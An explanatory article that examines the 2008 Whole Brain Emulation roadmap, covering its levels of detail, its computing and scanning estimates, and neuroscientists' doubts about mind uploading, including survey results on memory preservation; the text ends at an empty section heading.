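# The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and the Neuroscientists Who Doubt Uploading

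## What the roadmap assumes, and how much detail and computing it calls for

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading", would mean running a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaved essentially like the original. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone will. The best-known plan for doing it is Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which the field calls the roadmap.

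A brain works largely through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along thin branches. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection. A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which. Much of the dispute over uploading is about what an emulation would need beyond that map.

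### The Oxford workshop

On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, held a workshop on what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. The participants worked in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined an earlier white paper with the participants' additions and published the result as a first draft for others to correct. They justified studying emulation so early by its possible consequences, including the economic effects of copyable brains, which Robin Hanson, an economist at the workshop, had described.

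The roadmap also adopts the writer Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. It follows this rule fairly well, which makes it easier to criticise than most writing on the subject.

### What counts as an emulation

In computer science, one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions in software. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains and distinguish it from simulation, which copies a system's outward results. An emulation copies the internal chain of causes that produces those results, at some chosen level of description.

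The roadmap also formally defines the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose a system with inputs I has a state x that updates by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

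No model of a brain could pass a strict version of this test for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with very slightly different starting states will diverge. The roadmap therefore uses a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original brain might have done, but not necessarily what it would have done.

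The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of progress since the roadmap, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

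Building an emulation requires scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning must record the whole brain in enough detail (the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres) and detect whatever properties affect its function. Interpretation turns the images into a software model by tracing the neurons, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating how strongly each part acts. Simulation runs that model with a simulated or robotic body and an environment for the body to act in.

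Sandberg and Bostrom divide success into levels. The lowest are collections of data: an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two. The next level is a model that shows at least some basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of the species. An individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its individual emulation.

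Only an individual emulation would count as uploading in the usual sense. A species-generic emulation could be very useful to science, but it would not be any particular person.

The roadmap's three highest criteria for success are whether the emulation could fill a human social role such as a job, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. The roadmap lists these for completeness but sets them aside, as the workshop did with questions of mind, identity and ethics. The roadmap's feasibility claims therefore cover only behaviour and internal dynamics.

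### Six assumptions

The plan depends on six assumptions about computing and neuroscience.

Computability is the assumption that a digital computer could in principle compute whatever the brain does, or at least that any uncomputable part has no effect on behaviour. Simulation tractability is the separate assumption that a computer people can actually build could run the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating a brain does not require understanding it as a whole, an assumption they call "non-organicism". A modeller instead needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If rhythmic firing across the cortex matters for thought, for instance, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some grasp of function is necessary to know which data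 matter and to test whether a model works.

The roadmap assumes component tractability, which means that scientists can understand the brain's parts, at whatever scale the emulation uses, well enough to model them accurately. It also assumes brain-centredness, which means that an emulation needs only the brain and some parts of the body, with a rough stand-in for the rest.

The remaining assumption, scale separation, is the most important. It is the assumption that one can replace processes below some size with a summary without changing what happens at larger scales. Lasers have this property. Their atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the beam's modes grow and decay using only large-scale quantities. Computers have it too, since one can emulate a chip's logic without tracking the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it because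 small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also simulating the small scale.

We don't yet know which of these a brain resembles. The roadmap cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. But that result concerns whole neurons, which every serious proposal would include anyway, and doesn't settle how much detail is needed below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simple model of signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry of the synapse, or that average concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that small columns of cortex could replace individual neurons.

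Sandberg and Bostrom write that if no such scale could be shown to exist, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Models of particular brain processes might still be useful, but they would not reproduce the causal workings of the whole brain. They propose testing this by modeling the same piece of nervous system at several resolutions and comparing each model with the tissue. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the question of which biological details matter central and unresolved.

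### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, supplied a scale of eleven levels of detail at which one might model a brain. Level 1 represents whole mental modules, as classic AI programs did, and the levels above it include more and more of the biology, up to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11.

At level 4, the spiking neural network, each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model tracks which neuron connects to which, whether each is firing, and how the state of each synapse changes.

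Level 5 adds electrophysiology. The modeller divides every neuron's branches into short compartments and treats each one as an electrical circuit, in which the membrane acts as a capacitor and its ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) act as variable resistors. The model must track voltages, currents and ion concentrations in every compartment. A single neuron can then do some computing within its own branches, which a level 4 neuron cannot do.

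Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment. The levels from 7 onward add proteins, then the states and positions of protein complexes, and finally single molecules.

Crude brain models need little computing power, but building them requires a deep understanding of what each brain region does. Modeling the brain at the molecular level relies instead on well-understood physics, but it takes enormous amounts of data and computing power.

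In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain takes at least level 4, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and chemical signalling probably takes level 6. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

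The voters were the workshop's guests. Carboncopies, an organisation working on a revised roadmap, names thirteen, including the nanotechnology theorists Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, the philosopher Toby Ord, Hanson, and specialists in brain imaging and modelling such as Fiala and Randal Koene. The group was small and mixed, and already interested in emulation. Its vote explains why the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6, but it is weak evidence that the other levels are unnecessary.

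### The computing estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing load in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). They multiply the number of things the model tracks by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second of brain time. At level 5, they count 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, or 10¹⁵ compartments in total. With 1,000 operations per compartment per update and 10,000 updates per second, the total is 10²² FLOPS.

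The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap allows eight bytes of memory per connection at level 4 and ten one-byte variables per compartment at level 5. Simulating the body and its surroundings would add several hundred teraFLOPS (10¹² FLOPS each), which is negligible compared with the computing needed for the brain.

| Level | Entities | Printed FLOPS | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year at $1 million, supercomputer trend | Earliest year at $1 million, commodity trend |
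|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

The years mark when a $1 million computer would be fast enough for real-time emulation. Computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the commodity computer trend. A project with $1 billion could reach that speed 11.1 or 19.1 years earlier, respectively, which would bring level 5 to about 2022 or 2049. Enough memory would be available sooner, in 2019 for both level 4 and level 5. The roadmap concludes that if level 5 models are enough, full human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

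Some of this arithmetic is wrong. At level 4, the printed inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 time steps multiply to 10¹⁹, but the table gives 10¹⁸. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the lower figure. At level 5, the roadmap lists the thousand operations as a per-millisecond figure, so the total per second should be 10²¹, a tenth of what the table gives. By the roadmap's own estimate, each error moves a date by only about five years.

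An appendix to the roadmap contains a much larger error. For a model with the same 10¹⁵ compartments and 14 bytes in each, it gives a memory requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The correct product is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or about 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the figure in the main table. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the inflated number as the upper end of the roadmap's storage range.

The supercomputer dates contain a separate error. Sandberg and Bostrom start that trend from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million. At that rate, $1 million would buy about 10¹³ FLOPS. With that starting point, the roadmap's own formula gives about 2026 for 10¹⁸ FLOPS and about 2041 for 10²². The printed years, 2019 and 2033, fit a budget of $100 million instead. The corrected dates still fall "before mid-century", but by a much smaller margin.

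### How the dates have fared

Hardware prices since 2008 can be used to check the roadmap's forecasts. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving lists the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOPS for about $10,000. A million dollars would therefore have bought a hundred of them, or 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The roadmap's supercomputer formula predicts about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for 2020, which is close for a twelve-year forecast. But the roadmap's printed table lists a figure for 2019 that is a hundred times the 10¹⁶ FLOPS a million dollars would have bought.

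Even this comparison makes the forecast look better than it should, because the V100 reaches that speed only in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, puts the usable speed of a later Nvidia chip, the H100, at 67 teraFLOPS for brain models, which cannot use the chip's fastest circuits. The essay doesn't give a price for the chip, but 10¹⁸ FLOPS would take about 15,000 of them, so a $1 million budget would allow about $67 for each.

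Complete supercomputers have fallen further behind. Japan's Fugaku delivered about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS for a budget of about $1 billion, by Coefficient Giving's figures. El Capitan, an American machine, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a system at $600 million. Computers therefore exist with the speed the roadmap lists for level 4, but they cost several hundred times the stated price. Level 5 remains out of reach on the roadmap's numbers. The same survey lists a theoretical peak of just over 10²⁰ low-precision FLOPS for xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s, about a hundredth of what level 5 requires.

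The survey's own estimates are lower. Its simpler scenario uses threshold-and-fire neurons, much like level 4. Its more detailed one gives each neuron five electrical compartments and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* attributes to the survey a figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS for the detailed scenario, or about 200,000 H100s. The survey's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the human-scale requirement at about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, the same to the nearest power of ten, and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory.

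This is about a thousandth of the roadmap's level 5 figure. Most of the difference comes from modelling each neuron with five compartments instead of ten thousand, so the lower figure isn't evidence that emulation has become a thousand times easier. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments or more, and that neither scenario includes neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells or the lasting synaptic changes that form new memories.

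Event-driven programs could also reduce the computing required, because they update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, while ordinary programs update everything at every time step. The roadmap predicted little gain from this in densely connected networks. The 2025 survey estimates a reduction of several orders of magnitude, though the gain shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

The main bottleneck has also changed. Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power as one of the two factors most likely to hold emulation back, along with money for large scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues point instead to memory and the links between chips. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. A cluster may therefore have enough FLOPS to emulate a brain but still spend most of its time waiting for data.

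All of these figures are for emulating a particular brain, while the much lower estimates in debates about AI are for matching what brains can do, which a system could do without reproducing any particular one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, adopts Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for matching the brain's competence in a brain-like way. The roadmap's requirements for emulation run from 10¹⁵ FLOPS at level 3 to 10³⁰ at level 9, and faster chips cannot narrow that range. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, complained that people who assume a number of operations for the brain and then work out the energy required can get any answer they want. Forecasts of when emulation will arrive have the same weakness, since they depend on a level of detail that nobody has yet established.

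### A neuroscientist's reply

Kenneth Miller, a professor of neuroscience at Columbia University and co-director of its Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, made the sceptical case in an October 2015 New York Times essay, "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?" Miller studies models of brain circuits, which an emulation would need. In a passage quoted in *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015), he sees no reason in principle why people could not one day reconstruct a working brain from its structure, "in the very far future". But he thinks the necessary detail quite likely goes far beyond what any current method could preserve in a dead brain. In the extract in Slashdot's *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*, he argues that scientists are a long way from a mammalian connectome and that even a finished one would fall far short of a mind. Part of the reason, according to another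 extract in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), is that neurons differ in how they respond to the same input, and all their parts keep changing as the brain learns.

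## Can a preserved brain be scanned in enough detail?

An emulation can include only information that survives in the dead brain and that a scanner can read. Miller doubted both preservation and scanning, and the evidence on each has changed a good deal since he wrote.

### How a scan works

Most proposals, including the roadmap's, involve taking the brain apart. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destructive scanning because it is technically the simplest. It lets engineers freeze the tissue, soak it in chemicals and expose it to radiation that would kill living cells.

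The established method uses an electron microscope. Laboratory staff first fix the brain with chemicals that bond its proteins in place. They stain the cell membranes with osmium or other heavy metals so they stand out, then set the tissue in hard plastic. A diamond knife shaves off slices about 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the microscope images each one.

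Software lines up the images, corrects for stretching and fills in damaged patches. It then traces the outline of every neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses, which have a cluster of tiny bubbles of neurotransmitter on one side and a dark band on the other. Tracing programs sometimes split one neuron into fragments or merge two neurons into one, and people have to scroll through the images to find these errors. Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 survey of emulation research, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

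### Resolution and data

The workshop's resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres follows from the thinnest parts of a neuron. Axons, the branches that carry signals out, and the necks of spines, the small stubs that receive many of those signals, can be as narrow as about 50 nanometres. A program needs several pixels across a branch to follow it, and at 5 nanometres per pixel, the thinnest branches are about ten pixels wide. The thickness of the slice limits resolution in the third direction.

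Each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre contains 8 × 10¹⁴ of them. A human brain of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, contains roughly 10²¹ voxels. The roadmap gives 1.1 × 10²¹ in one place and 1.4 × 10²¹ in another, though the higher figure would imply a brain of 1.75 litres. At one byte per voxel, 10²¹ voxels take up a billion terabytes.

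An estimate based on real tissue is nearly the same. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The map takes up 1.4 million gigabytes, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times the volume, so its map would take up about 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes.

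Sandberg and Bostrom expected engineers to extract the wiring as they went and discard the raw images, so nobody would have to store them all at once. Assuming that only a tenth of the brain would need the full resolution, they estimated that 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams recording a million voxels per second per beam, would finish the imaging in under four years. Slicing the brain would take about three and a half years with another 1,000 machines, each cutting ten times as fast as the best machine of 2008.

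### What electron microscopes miss

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse in shades of grey, which reveals only part of what the synapse does. Synapses with a thick dark band on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Large bubbles with dark centres suggest that a synapse releases dopamine or one of a few similar chemicals. The strength of a synapse is much harder to judge from its shape.

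The roadmap gives the example of the many "silent" synapses whose membranes lack AMPA receptors, the proteins that normally pass on fast excitatory signals. Stimulation can make a silent synapse active, but silent and active synapses look the same in electron micrographs. A model built only from these images could therefore include connections that did almost nothing in the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a scan may have to detect at least the AMPA receptors. They call estimating such properties from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan.

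The 2008 Roadmap says that microscopes already seem to have the resolution that level 5 models need. But a sharper grey image would still not distinguish a silent synapse from an active one. The Roadmap suggests array tomography as a remedy, in which a technician stains each slice with fluorescent antibodies, images it, washes the stain out, repeats this with other antibodies and finally images the slice with an electron microscope.

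Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, is now the more promising option. A gel infused into the tissue swells and pulls its parts away from one another. Light microscopes cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, but when tissue is swollen to twenty times its original width, they can distinguish details of about 10 nanometres. Fluorescent dyes can then mark chosen proteins, including receptors. The non-profit E11 Bio also gives each neuron its own combination of protein "barcodes", so neighbouring cells appear in different colours and are easier to trace.

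In principle, a dye for AMPA receptors would solve the problem of silent synapses. But Miller points out that a synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and nobody knows how many of them a scan must record. Schons allows that a scan might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. The size of the expanded tissue is also a problem. Expanding a human brain to twenty times its width would increase its volume 8,000-fold, producing nearly ten cubic metres of gel.

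### Miller's estimate and the replies

Miller's first argument in 2015 was about size. Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain* reports that the best map at the time covered about 1,700 synapses, roughly one hundred-billionth of the brain's total. In *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, the biologist PZ Myers quotes Miller as saying that nobody has a realistic estimate of when a brain-size connectome will arrive, and that his own "wild guess" is "centuries".

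Miller gave a much longer estimate for preservation. He thought it would be a very long time, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", before anyone could preserve a brain in enough detail for a later civilisation to recreate the mind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepted Miller's account of the brain's complexity but said he had ignored how fast technology advances. Marcus argued that two hundred years ago nobody could have imagined sequencing a genome, let alone for a thousand dollars, and he expected uploading within "a century or two at most". Myers answered that biologists can sequence a genome cheaply but still cannot explain in detail how it produces a cell. So although genome sequencing is a good precedent for fast brain scanning, it is a weak one for building a working model of the brain.

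The Brain Preservation Foundation, which assesses methods for preserving brains, disputed the estimate of thousands or millions of years. Its reply, *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015), points to aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. In this method, a technician pumps a fixative through the blood vessels, which locks the molecules in place within minutes, then adds antifreeze so that the brain can be stored cold without ice damage. The foundation has an interest in the matter because it wants people to be free to choose preservation, and the method was then competing for its prize.

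The method later won both of the foundation's prizes, in 2016 with a rabbit brain and in 2018 with a pig brain. These results weaken Miller's claim that no method could preserve enough, at least for the wiring. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, write that the method has been shown to preserve the connectome but is only expected to keep proteins, fats and nucleic acids in place. The method loses the brain's electrical activity and the differences in ion concentration that drive it.

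The prize-winning brains also came from laboratory animals and were preserved under controlled conditions. After an ordinary death, a person's brain usually goes some time without blood flow before anyone can begin preserving it, and cells and synapses may be lost in the meantime.

### What researchers have mapped since 2015

In *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*, Yin, Brittain and colleagues (2020) report cutting more than a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into over 26,500 slices and imaging them in under six months, which produced more than two million gigabytes of data. The MICrONS project, a consortium studying mouse vision, reconstructed a block of similar size containing about half a billion synapses. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* gives the block's dimensions as 870 × 1,300 × 820 micrometres,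 large enough to contain all the receiving branches of a typical cortical neuron.

The human sample from 2024 contains about 57,000 cells, including 16,000 neurons, and 150 million synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) reports that both this sample and the mouse block were imaged with pixels 4 to 8 nanometres wide and slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, which is close to the workshop's specification. Also in 2024, after five years of work, researchers published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

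The human sample has almost 90,000 times as many synapses as the map Miller cited, which appeared nine years earlier. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* notes that the sample is still only a millionth of a brain. If maps kept growing at the same rate, mapping a whole brain would take about eleven more years.

That projection is far too optimistic. Software found most of the connections in the cubic-millimetre samples, and people have checked only some of them, so their counts can't be compared with those from a small, carefully reconstructed piece. Further growth also requires many more machines. At the speed Yin and colleagues achieved, one pipeline would need about 600,000 years for a human brain, and finishing in ten years would take 60,000 pipelines.

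No group had mapped a whole mouse brain when Schons wrote in 2026. A project that the US National Institutes of Health began in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### From a mouse to a human

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging for a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. It estimated that proofreading would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project could take up to 17 years.

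The proofreading figure works out to $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons puts the current cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain, so Wellcome had already assumed a large drop in cost.

AI has since provided much of it. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of checked examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would bring Wellcome's figure down to between $90 million and $260 million, roughly the cost of the imaging. He suggests in one passage that a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million, and in another that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Nobody has carried out such a scan, so these figures are forecasts.

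A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Multiplying Wellcome's original figures by that factor gives about $250 billion to $370 billion for imaging and $9 trillion to $26 trillion for proofreading. An eightyfold saving would reduce the proofreading cost to between $110 billion and $320 billion. Schons extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, assuming proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

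That assumption matters a great deal. PATHFINDER's reported speed is 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours and a human brain about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for about nine million people.

Miller's estimate of "centuries" now looks too pessimistic for a mouse brain. It could still be right for a human brain, but the obstacles are cost and the number of machines, and both can change quickly if governments or companies decide to pay.

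### Does every molecule matter?

Myers goes further than Miller, arguing that copying a particular person would mean freezing the brain instantly, recording the position and state of every molecule, and restarting the copy all at once. He thinks this runs into physical limits that better scanners would not overcome.

A scan can probably ignore the brain activity under way at the moment of death. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom note that people have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped, and were still themselves. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review by McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and others, adds that surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, without major harm to long-term memory or personality. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to lose its most recent memories. They rate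 it "very unlikely" that it would need the rest of the brain's momentary state, though they concede that most scanning methods would fail if it did.

Despite these cases, a scan may still need to record molecules. Cooling a brain stops it firing but leaves its proteins in place, and some of them may store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which spines on mature neurons disappeared in the cold and grew back in the same places on warming. Something other than the spines must have marked those places, and a scan of the chilled tissue might have missed it as well as the spines.

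In the comments under Myers's post, a reader objects that a copy need only be as close to the original as a person is to who they were the night before. Myers replies that the person of the night before was just as complex and coherent, while errors in a scan would be scattered at random. But he concedes that getting the synapses, proteins and ion concentrations approximately right might produce something approximately like the original person, though one who had suffered a severe head injury. So the dispute is about how much error a brain can tolerate, which nobody has measured.

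### What neuroscientists expect

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists where the brain stores long-term memories. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people who had presented at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The 312 respondents were 33 engram researchers and 279 COSYNE presenters, response rates of 12.1% and 7.3%. About three-quarters finished the survey, which offered a reward of $75 or $20.

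Most of them, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and their strengths rather than molecular details. However, a majority also said that a scan would have to record the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Only 45.6% agreed that anyone could in theory read even one specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, molecules included, while 32.1% disagreed.

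The survey then asked how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents were close to the median. The median was 30% among engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

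The median was 40% for a whole brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories if modellers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal's brain cells. For a person whose brain is preserved at death, modellers will normally have recordings only from other people.

Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, so the researchers are not neutral about preservation. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should not have attracted unusually many uploading enthusiasts. Even a perfect sample would show only what neuroscientists believe, not how brains store memories. The questions also assumed ideal preservation, which is seldom possible when people actually die.

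The respondents' median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of an emulation was 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median estimate was 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance. These dates are much closer to Marcus's estimate of a century or two than to Miller's estimate of thousands of years, but the form had no option between 2200 and "Never", so nobody could have given Miller's answer.

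## Does a wiring diagram yield a working brain model?

A scan that recovered every connection in a brain would still leave out most of the numbers a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse and how much input makes a neuron fire. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to estimate these values from the images or from chemical labels. They considered this the hardest step and thought researchers needed at least a tentative method for it before judging whether emulation was viable.

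### Filling in the numbers

The roadmap describes a database of cortical neurons that includes 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic measurements. In living tissue, researchers get the electrical values by injecting current into a cell, recording its response and having a program adjust a model neuron until it responds the same way. Different combinations of values can produce the same activity, so a modeller may not need the exact ones. But the combinations that work lie in narrow, separate regions, so a model neuron with roughly correct values may still behave wrongly.

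A dead brain can't respond to current, so researchers would have to infer its electrical properties from features that survive in preserved tissue. One is gene activity, because the activity of certain ion-channel genes correlates strongly with the currents those channels carry. Another is synapse size. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy in 2021 and found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. Schons adds that it is unclear how well such rules apply to other individuals, brain regions or species.

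Sandberg and Bostrom also listed thirteen features of the brain that might complicate a model. They informally rated how likely an emulation is to need each feature and how serious a problem including it would be.

| Feature | Needed for emulation? | Implementation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic adaptation (brief changes in strength with use) | Very likely | Minor |
| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
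| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission (signals that diffuse between cells) | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelled branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia (non-neuronal brain cells) | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects (currents spilling into neighbouring neurons) | Possible | Medium |
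| Brain activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The "minor" ratings make sense as estimates of the extra software and computing needed. Synaptic adaptation usually adds one to three variables per synapse. A newly discovered neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole groups of neurons respond, would be modeled much as the known ones are.

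But these ratings leave out the work of discovering what each chemical does. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008, and elsewhere in the roadmap they call it "a sizeable challenge" to build quantitative models of what these chemicals do. Seventeen years later, Schons reported that brain emulation models still included neither neuromodulators nor glia. "Minor" was too optimistic, because even the known chemicals have proved a serious problem.

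### Miller's argument from changing synapses

Miller's second argument, in the extract in *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, would apply even to a complete connectome. A connectome might give an average strength for each connection, but the actual strength keeps changing. Each signal alters it, often sharply, for milliseconds to tens of seconds. Over minutes to years, learning changes both the overall strength and the pattern of these brief alterations, and the details differ from synapse to synapse. Miller compares using a fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

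Sandberg and Bostrom had already allowed for the brief changes, which their table lists as "synaptic adaptation". Miller's harder point is about how easily each synapse changes. He suggests that synapses need their thousand or more kinds of protein partly to control this. If all synapses changed easily, new experiences would soon overwrite old memories, and if none did, the brain could hardly form new ones. On the theories Miller favours, each synapse keeps adjusting how easily it changes, based on its past activity. An emulation that got the strengths of the synapses right, but not how easily they change, might therefore start with the right memories and then lose them.

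The Brain Preservation Foundation replied that modellers had already moved beyond fixed strengths. It pointed to Blue Brain, a Swiss project that had simulated a piece of rat cortex and modelled hundreds of aspects of the neuron. The foundation saw no reason later models couldn't add whatever else proved necessary, including hormones and the brainstem chemicals that control sleep and attention. It also argued that the brain is noisy and highly redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on single molecules.

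Adding a variable to a model is easy, but the foundation did not explain how anyone would find its value for each of 100 trillion synapses in a dead brain. The argument from noise is better, but it only shows that a synapse's behavior doesn't depend on individual molecules. The behavior could still depend on how many receptors of each type the synapse has, and a scan would have to record or infer those numbers.

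Miller did not show that a scan must measure all thousand proteins. The roadmap cites work by Ajay and Bhalla on the roughly 200 chemicals involved in plasticity, the changes in synapses that activity causes. Many of these chemicals may redundantly carry out the same few core functions. If so, a scan might need only a handful of chemical markers to determine how changeable a synapse is, but nobody has shown which ones.

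The foundation was also willing to accept some losses, such as the loss of perineuronal nets, structures around neurons that may regulate how easily synapses change. If preservation destroyed them, an emulation could use an average human version. The person would keep their memories but lose whatever was distinctive about how they learned.

### Is the wiring enough?

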